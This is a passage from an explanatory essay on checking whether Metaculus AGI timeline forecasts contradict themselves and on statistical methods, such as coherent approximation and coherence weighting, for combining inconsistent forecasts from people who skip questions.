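An analyst who has the answers to each question but can't match them to people can still calculate the minimum number of people who contradict themselves. Suppose that, among people who answered both questions, 60% give general AI a probability of at least 45%, and 60% give the robot less than 45%. At least 20% must be in both groups, and they have rated general AI as more likely than something it requires.

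### Who broke the relation, and when

Suppose 12 of the 100 people in the overlap group rated general AI as more likely than the robot. The dates of their forecasts help to explain why. If 9 of them entered their two forecasts more than six months apart, they may have changed their minds and updated only one question. If the other 3 entered both in the same week, that explanation doesn't apply to them, although they might have misread the criteria.

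A difference of one percentage point could be rounding, so anyone counting contradictions should allow a tolerance, or at least report how large the contradictions are. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* has both a measure based on guaranteed improvements in score and a "frequentist" metric, which compares the size of a contradiction with the expected random error.

Counting inconsistent forecasters is harder for a gap question. A person whose median dates are 35 months apart and whose median gap is 25 months may be coherent, as Zoe was. To find out, the analyst would need the person's full probability curves for both dates and the gap, and would have to check whether one set of scenarios could fit all three. A question's date range can also hide the gap. If the last available date is 2050, someone who chooses it might mean 2050 or 2090, so the analyst can't infer the gap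 they have in mind.

The overlap group may also be unrepresentative. People who answer several linked questions are probably keener than average and more likely to have compared their answers. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025) analysed a small Metaculus tournament in which participants made about ten forecasts on average, but the median was three. A few very active people therefore made a large share of the forecasts, and they are probably overrepresented in any overlap group. Metaculus collects no demographic data on forecasters, so an analyst would have to look for differences in how they forecast.

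If the overlap group turns out to be coherent, contradictions within it did not cause the displayed mismatch. Forecasters who answered only one question can't have contradicted themselves across the two, whatever they privately believe. The overlap group's coherence is only weak evidence of how coherent these forecasters would have been had they answered both.

### How much could be chance

With 100 people in the overlap group, some of these differences could be sampling noise. A bootstrap estimates how much. It treats the observed forecasters as a stand-in for the wider population and works like this:

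1. Draw 100 people at random from the overlap group, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some people appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the people who answered only the first question and those who answered only the second.
2. Recompute all three parts of the difference.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results for each part.

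The first step draws people rather than forecasts, so that each person's two answers stay together. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points within each group, and a correlation of 0.95 between the same person's answers to the two questions. The intervals would be roughly these:

| Part | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Selection effect on the robot question | +6 | 2 to 10 |
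| Difference within the overlap group | −5 | −7 to −3 |
| Selection effect on the general AI question | +7 | 2 to 12 |
| Total | +8 | 4 to 12 |

If the analyst instead drew the overlap group's answers to each question separately, the interval for the middle part would run from −13 to +3, and it would no longer be clear that the group put the two events in the right order. Keeping each person's answers together cancels out shared optimism, since most people who are optimistic on one question are optimistic on the other.

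Bootstrap intervals are less dependable for medians. Forecasters like round numbers, so the median may stay at 40% in most resamples and jump to 45% in the rest. The method also treats forecasters as independent, which they are not on Metaculus, and it can't show what people who skipped a question would have forecast.

### When only the aggregates are public

Readers usually have only the displayed figures, but they can still check whether any single pool of coherent forecasters, weighted equally, could have produced them. If none could, at least one of these is true: the pools differed, the weights differed, someone was incoherent, or the site uses a different aggregation rule from the one the reader assumed. If such a pool could exist, the figures don't prove that anything went wrong.

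An average of coherent forecasts is coherent. So for means and mixtures of forecasts on unconditional questions, the test is whether one person could consistently hold all the displayed forecasts at once.

The median needs more work. Suppose a site asks separately whether a company, a government or someone else will build the first AGI, and the medians are 50%, 45% and 40%, a total of 135%. Could coherent people do that? It only matters whether each person's answer is below, at or above each median, so people fall into at most 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 types, some of which no coherent person can belong to. Let each type's share of the population be a variable, and look for the shares that make a number *z* as large as possible under these conditions:

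- No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1.
- For each question, the people at or above the displayed median make up at least *z* of the population.
- For each question, the people at or below the displayed median also make up at least *z*.

If *z* can be more than one half, a population of coherent people exists with exactly those medians. If it can't, no population with an odd number of people will do. (An even number brings back the nuisance of averaging the two middle answers.) This is a linear program, which means a search for the best values of some variables when the goal and all the conditions involve only sums and fixed multiples of them. Ordinary software solves one of this size instantly, but three types are enough to solve this one by hand:

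| | Company | Government | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Type 2 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Type 3 | 15% | 45% | 40% |

Everyone here is at or below all three medians, so only the other condition matters. Writing *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ for the shares, it requires

*x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ *z*, *x*₁ + *x*₃ ≥ *z* and *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≥ *z*

Adding these gives 2 ≥ 3*z*, so *z* is at most 2/3, and a population with one third of each type reaches that maximum. Including other types can't raise *z*, because a forecaster at or above all three medians would have probabilities totaling at least 135%. The displayed medians pass the test, even though they add up to 135%.

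Medians of 70%, 45% and 20% also total 135%, but they fail the test because the first two add up to 115%. When every forecaster is coherent, the medians for two mutually exclusive outcomes can't total more than 100%.

Medians always fail the test if they are in the wrong order, such as 48% for general AI and 40% for the robot it requires. Every coherent person gives the robot at least as high a probability as general AI, and taking medians across the same people preserves that order.

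But the ordering test depends heavily on the same people answering both questions. Suppose 100 people answer both, and 50 give each event 30% while the other 50 give each event 60%. One newcomer answers only the general AI question and says 60%, and another answers only the robot question and says 30%. The site then shows a median of 60% for general AI and 30% for the robot. All 102 people are coherent, and 100 of the 101 forecasters on each question answered both. A crowd split so evenly is unusual, but a reader who sees only the two medians can't rule it out.

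### The 57 months and the 26 months again

The first check leaves some doubt about *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, because the poster could not tell which definition of weak AGI the gap question used. The poster quoted all three forecasts as current, so timing is probably not the problem. A difference in aggregation rules is also unlikely, since Metaculus probably uses a mixture for all three. The post doesn't give equal-weight figures, and checks five and six need individual forecasts, so only the feasibility test remains.

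The three medians pass this test easily. Suppose three people expect weak AGI in January 2026, April 2026 and November 2028, and general AI 84, 26 and 26 months later, respectively. Their median dates are April 2026 for weak AGI and January 2031 for general AI, which are 57 months apart, but their median gap is 26 months.

Three medians are easy to satisfy, so it would be better to test more of each curve. The post gives only medians, but the Metaculus pages from late October 2025 also show quartiles:

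| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | 9 April 2026 | 27 September 2027 | May 2031 |
| General AI | 13 October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| Gap | 9.5 months | 32.8 months | 135 months |

The median dates are more than 68 months apart, about twice the median gap. Even so, one coherent forecaster could hold all nine figures. Here are four equally likely scenarios:

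| Weak AGI | Gap | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 180 months | February 2041 |
| January 2027 | 18 months | July 2028 |
| January 2029 | 36 months | January 2032 |
| January 2046 | 6 months | July 2046 |

The quartiles and median divide each row of the first table into four ranges, and each column of the second table has exactly one entry in each range. (A real forecaster would spread the probability around these dates rather than put it all on four months.)

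Those scenarios are rather contrived, because the earliest weak AGI comes with the longest gap and the latest with the shortest. But a more natural set of beliefs does almost as well. Suppose that the wait for weak AGI and the gap after it are independent, and that each follows a smooth, lopsided curve through its published quartiles. (The calculation here uses a bell curve for the logarithm of each wait, with a different width on either side of the median.) Adding the two waits gives these probabilities for general AI:

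| General AI by | Calculated from the other two questions | Shown by Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2028 | 25% | 25% |
| Mid-June 2033 | 50% | 50% |
| Mid-June 2045 | 73% | 75% |

The fit is very good. Forecasters on the gap question gave a 25% chance that more than 11 years would pass between the two events, and the forecast for weak AGI also had a long tail. Those tails make the median date for general AI much later than the date you get by adding 33 months to the median for weak AGI. Choosing another curve, or assuming some correlation between the two waits, would change the calculated probabilities slightly.

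So in October 2025, the forecasts on the three questions largely agreed, and the apparent contradiction came from comparing their medians. The LessWrong figures may well have the same explanation, because the ratio between the two delays was similar (57 to 26, compared with 68 to 33). We would need the quartiles from the time of the post to confirm this.

A good fit between aggregates doesn't show that the individual forecasters were coherent. Some people might have entered gaps that were too short for their own dates and others gaps that were too long, with the errors cancelling out. It also doesn't show that the few hundred people on the gap question had the same views as the much larger crowds on the date questions. If the overlap group's median dates were only 35 months apart, for example, selection would have to be part of the explanation. Given the public figures, though, the mismatch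 itself can't be used as evidence that Metaculus forecasters contradict themselves.

### What data Metaculus releases

Anyone with a Metaculus account can get more data than the website displays. According to its API documentation, Metaculus provides the history of each question's aggregate with start and end times, so readers can compare two questions at the same moment. It offers both recency-weighted and equally weighted aggregates. For date and gap questions, each aggregate is a full probability curve. These data are enough for the first three checks and for a much stricter feasibility test than one based on quartiles.

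The stricter test is another linear program. Its variables are the probabilities of each pair of months, one for weak AGI and one for general AI. These must add up to the weak AGI curve when grouped by weak AGI month, to the general AI curve when grouped by general AI month, and to the gap curve when grouped by the number of months between the two. If no set of probabilities meets all three conditions, the curves cannot be equally weighted averages of coherent forecasts from a single pool of people.

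Metaculus also has an Aggregation Explorer for viewing alternative aggregates. According to the Metaculus FAQ, it is the only place to see the retired Metaculus Prediction. Older tools such as MetaculR, which predates Metaculus's 2024 API reorganisation, may need repair before they can read the current data. In *Updates to Metaculus API*, christian listed the changes that would break existing code, including the removal of an old field for the unweighted Community Prediction.

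Individual forecasts are harder to get. According to the documentation, the downloadable file for each question contains "individual and aggregated forecasts". But only users approved by Metaculus can select forecasters by ID, and only they and the site's administrators can download a whole project at once. It is unclear from the documentation whether an ordinary user's file identifies forecasters well enough to match them across questions, which an overlap analysis requires.

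Researchers have obtained individual forecasters' data before. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) used 1,275 forecasts from 442 Metaculus users on six questions, an average of 2.9 each. The typical overlap in forecasters between two questions was therefore probably far from complete, even though Metaculus had advertised the questions to all its users. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* started from 471 forecasts by 47 people.

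No one seems to have published an overlap analysis of the AGI questions. *Forecasting AGI*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, compares AGI questions from Metaculus and several prediction markets, but it uses their aggregate forecasts.

A small analysis might be possible without special access. People who comment on a Metaculus question can attach their latest forecast, and users can search comments by question or author. An analyst could look for people who attached forecasts to comments on the gap question and both date questions. The gap question has few comments, so the sample would be tiny, and people who explain themselves in public may be more careful than the rest. A much better test would use the matched forecasts of the 357 people on the gap question, which the analyst would have to request from Metaculus. It would need data from only three questions.

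## Combining forecasts when people are inconsistent or skip questions

Readers of AGI forecasts may need one coherent set of probabilities, meaning a set that doesn't contradict itself, even if nobody knows why the published forecasts conflict. Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, asked how to produce such a set when some people are incoherent and different people answer different questions. Their coherent approximation principle is to use the coherent set closest to all the forecasts people gave.

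### The nearest coherent forecasts

Let *f*ᵢⱼ be forecaster *i*'s probability for event *j*, and let *p*ⱼ be the combined probability for that event. The method looks for the coherent *p*'s that minimise

sum of (*p*ⱼ − *f*ᵢⱼ)² over every forecast that anyone gave

Someone who skipped a question adds nothing to the sum for that question. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, show that minimising this simpler sum gives the same answer:

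*N*₁(*p*₁ − *m*₁)² + *N*₂(*p*₂ − *m*₂)² + …

where *N*ⱼ is the number of people who answered question *j* and *m*ⱼ is the plain mean of their answers. If the means are already coherent, the method leaves them alone. This always happens when coherent people all answer every question.

Averaging coherent forecasts can give an incoherent result when forecasters skip questions. In an example from Predd and colleagues, Alice gives one event 75% and a second event 20%. Bob gives the first event 60% and both events together 40%. Chris gives 0% to the second event and to both together. Each forecaster is coherent, but the means are 67.5% for the first event, 10% for the second and 20% for both, and the chance of both events can't be higher than the chance of the second. The nearest coherent forecasts are 67.5%, 15% and 15%.

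Now take the invented site from the previous section, where 500 people gave general AI before 2035 a mean of 48% and 200 people gave the robot it requires a mean of 40%. The nearest coherent pair makes the two probabilities equal, because if there were any room between them, at least one could move closer to its mean without breaking the order. The best common value is the mean of all 700 forecasts:

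(500 × 48 + 200 × 40) / 700 = 45.7%

The general AI forecast falls by 2.3 points and the robot forecast rises by 5.7. The robot forecast moves 2.5 times as far because the general AI question had 2.5 times as many forecasters. If a question with 97 forecasters conflicted in this way with one that had 1,900, the forecast from the smaller pool would move 95% of the distance between them.

This would be sensible if all the forecasts were noisy estimates of the same underlying probabilities. Predd and colleagues point out that, if the errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, the method finds the coherent probabilities under which the observed forecasts are most likely. A larger pool should then have more influence, but not if it is large because a famous question attracts a particular kind of person.

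The corrected probability is 45.7% for both events, which also implies that there is no chance a robot will assemble the car before 2035 without general AI. The 100 people who answered both questions gave that a 5% chance on average. The method stops as soon as the numbers are coherent, so it often ends on an extreme case like this.

### Does the correction make forecasts more accurate?

Predd and colleagues proved that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones improves the total Brier score, whatever happens. For the invented site, count the squared error of each mean once for every person in its pool:

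| By 2035 | Total error before | Total error after |
|---|---|---|
| Both general AI and the robot arrive | 207.2 | 206.3 |
| Only the robot arrives | 187.2 | 163.4 |
| Neither arrives | 147.2 | 146.3 |

The guaranteed gain is small and applies only to the total. If neither arrives, the squared error of the robot forecast rises from 0.16 to 0.21.

Predd and colleagues also tested a fast version of the method on five sets of forecasts. Each participant judged 34 randomly chosen events, of which 10 were simple and 24 were combinations such as "A and B" or "A or not B". These are the Brier scores:

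| Subject | People | Average individual | Plain mean | Coherent approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First basketball game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second basketball game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston property and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Coherent approximation beat the plain mean every time, by 3% to 14%. The gain was largest for stocks, perhaps because those forecasts were spread over 30 basic events instead of 10, so each event had fewer answers and the answers about related events helped more.

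A second measure compared the average probability people gave to events that happened with the average they gave to events that didn't. Coherent approximation did better than the plain mean on four data sets and tied on the fifth. But on four of the five, making each person's own forecasts coherent did better than both.

These are encouraging results for short-term questions, but AGI forecasters choose which questions to answer. Random assignment removed that problem from the experiments.

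The fast version exists because *n* yes-or-no events can combine in up to 2ⁿ ways, which is more than a billion for 30 events. Instead of handling every combination at once, Predd and colleagues correct small groups of linked questions in turn, then repeat the process because fixing one group can make another incoherent. This took about 10 seconds on the stock data, which had 1,598 forecasts, compared with several hours for an earlier method. However, the final numbers may not be the nearest coherent ones, or even fully coherent. A handful of AGI questions wouldn't need the shortcut.

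Conditional questions, such as the chance of a catastrophe *if* AGI arrives in the 2030s, are harder because the chain rule multiplies two unknown probabilities. The standard proofs that there is a single nearest answer and that accuracy always improves therefore don't apply.

### Giving more weight to coherent people

The method above counts every forecast equally, including forecasts from people who contradict themselves. One refinement is to correct each person's answers separately, measure how far they had to move, and give less weight to people whose answers moved further. The distance is

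*d* = √(sum of (original answer − corrected answer)²)

*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) introduced weights of this kind. One version sets a person's weight at *e*^(−*βd*), so a larger *β* reduces an incoherent person's weight more. Suppose someone gives general AI 60% and the robot 40%. The nearest coherent answers are 50% and 50%, so *d* is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.141. Their weight is 0.87 if *β* is 1 and 0.24 if *β* is 10, compared with 1 for a coherent person. The method then multiplies each squared difference in the original formula by the weight of the person who gave that forecast.

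Wang and colleagues tested two weighting schemes on nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, made by about 16,000 people who gave roughly 30 each. One scheme weighted people by how incoherent their estimates were, and the other by how far their estimates deviated from the consensus. Both were significantly more accurate than unweighted coherent approximation and took about as long to run. The unweighted forecasts were also coherent, so the gain came from the weights. But all the estimates concerned one election, and state results tend to move together, so they provide much less evidence than estimates about half a million separate events would. *Improving aggregated forecasts of probability* (2011) used the same data and found that correcting for psychological bias in people's estimates also helped.

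In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) measured the gains from coherence weighting by reanalysing six experiments on other tasks. In two of them, 58 students judged statements on 60 general-knowledge topics, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. In the best case, weighting reduced average error by 21.4% compared with equal weights. In the other four, 2,858 people worked out probabilities from statistics about imaginary turtles, and the largest reduction was 38.0%.

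Collins and colleagues suggest two reasons for these gains. The turtle task required people to apply the rules of probability, so coherence was part of getting the right answer. In the general-knowledge task, coherence helped identify people who knew the facts. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will give the three linked statements 100%, 0% and 100% without thinking about consistency. The weights worked better when statements on other topics separated the linked ones, because people who were guessing then found it harder to stay consistent.

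Neither reason applies well to AGI. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive the way people know who walked on the moon, and someone who gives every AGI milestone 0% is coherent. In the turtle experiments, four participants answered 50% to everything, which was also coherent. Under the harshest weights, accuracy fell slightly as the simulated groups grew, because larger groups were more likely to include one of these people and give them a lot of influence.

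On a site like Metaculus, coherence weights could penalise the wrong people. Ada, who updated her general AI forecast after some news but forgot to update her weak AGI one, would count for less, while someone who ignored the news would keep full weight. Someone who answers only one by-date question would also get full weight. Only 12 of the 600 people on the invented site rated general AI as more likely than the robot, so the weights would reduce few people's influence.

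### Coherent numbers can still be wrong about the crowd

The unweighted correction depends only on each pool's mean and size. It would give 45.7% for the invented site whether people had misread the criteria, forgotten to update or never seen the other question, so it can't replace the tests for finding the cause.

It can't supply the opinions of people who stayed away, either. Suppose a crowd has 60 optimists and 40 sceptics, all coherent. Everyone answers the robot question, but the sceptics skip the one about general AI:

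| | General AI before 2035 | Robot before 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 optimists believe | 70% | 80% |
| 40 sceptics believe | 15% (skipped) | 20% |
| Whole crowd's mean belief | 48% | 56% |
| Mean of the answers given | 70% | 56% |
| Coherent approximation | 61% | 61% |

The correction moves the general AI forecast in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. It also moves the robot forecast away from 56%, which was what the crowd believed. If the sceptics had skipped both questions, the means would have been 70% and 80%, which are coherent, so the method would not have changed them.

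### Estimating the skipped answers

Anyone who gives the robot 20% can't coherently give general AI more than 20%, so the sceptics' answers about the robot limit what they could coherently say about general AI. Coherent approximation doesn't use that limit when it counts their answers. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, argues that a pooling method should take account of what people's answers commit them to.

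His criticism is clearest when the forecaster's other answers determine the skipped one. Suppose either a company, a government or someone else will build the first AGI. One forecaster gives these outcomes 10%, 40% and 50%. Another gives the first two 20% and 60% and leaves the third blank, although it must be 20% for the total to be 100%. Coherent approximation gives 11.25%, 46.25% and 42.5%. If the second forecaster fills in the 20%, the result changes to 15%, 50% and 35%, even though the answer adds no new information. Pettigrew proves that replacing squared distance with another smooth measure of distance doesn't solve the problem.

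He proposes filling in the missing answers first and then pooling as usual. For two forecasters whose blanks have only one coherent answer, he shows that averaging the completed forecasts gives a better expected Brier score than coherent approximation. The proof assumes that whether people skip a question is unrelated to what they believe, which may well be false for AGI questions.

When several answers would be coherent, Pettigrew chooses the least opinionated one, which spreads probability as evenly as the person's other answers and evidence allow. Entropy measures this evenness and equals −Σ *P* log *P*, summed over the possible scenarios. A sceptic who gives the robot 20% would be assigned 10% for general AI. That brings the crowd's mean to 46%, close to the true 48%.

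The same rule does badly in the other direction. If a sceptic gives general AI 10% and skips the robot question, the rule divides the remaining 90% equally between "robot only" and "neither", which gives them a 55% chance of the robot. Pettigrew designed the rule for groups that speak as one agent, such as co-authors on a scientific paper, where nobody should attribute strong opinions to a member who hasn't expressed them. That makes it reasonable for co-authors, but a poor way to estimate what a sceptic thinks.

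On the invented site, a better guess could come from the overlap group, which put the robot 5 points above general AI on average. An analyst could add 5 points to estimate each missing robot forecast and subtract 5 to estimate each missing general AI forecast. (A serious version would need a model that keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%.) The results depend heavily on the method:

| Method | General AI | Robot |
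|---|---|---|
| Plain means | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| Coherent approximation | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Least opinionated estimates for skipped answers | 42.8% | 63.3% |
| Estimates from the overlap group's 5-point difference | 44.8% | 49.8% |
| Overlap group only | 41.0% | 46.0% |

The fourth row looks the most believable, but it assumes that people who skipped a question see the same difference between the two milestones as people who answered both. The analyst can't test this with the existing forecasts and would have to ask some of the people who skipped a question to answer it.

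### Asking one panel everything

A platform could avoid most of these problems by asking one panel every linked question. The mean forecasts would need no correction if every member were coherent. If a few weren't, coherent approximation could be used to correct them, with no need to adjust for unequal pools.

The disadvantages are the panel's small size and the effort required of each person. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 30 points, the mean of a random panel of 100 has a standard error of 3 points. People who have to answer dozens of questions may also start to guess. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, a 2008 paper that developed coherent approximation further, argues for letting people choose which questions to answer, since even experts may prefer to assess only the events they feel comfortable judging.

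That is a good reason to let an economist skip a question about robotics. It is a weaker reason when someone skips questions about the world after AGI because they doubt AGI is coming, since their doubt is part of what the forecast should measure. People who refuse to join a panel would still be missing, but they would be missing from every question, so their absence couldn't make one answer contradict another.
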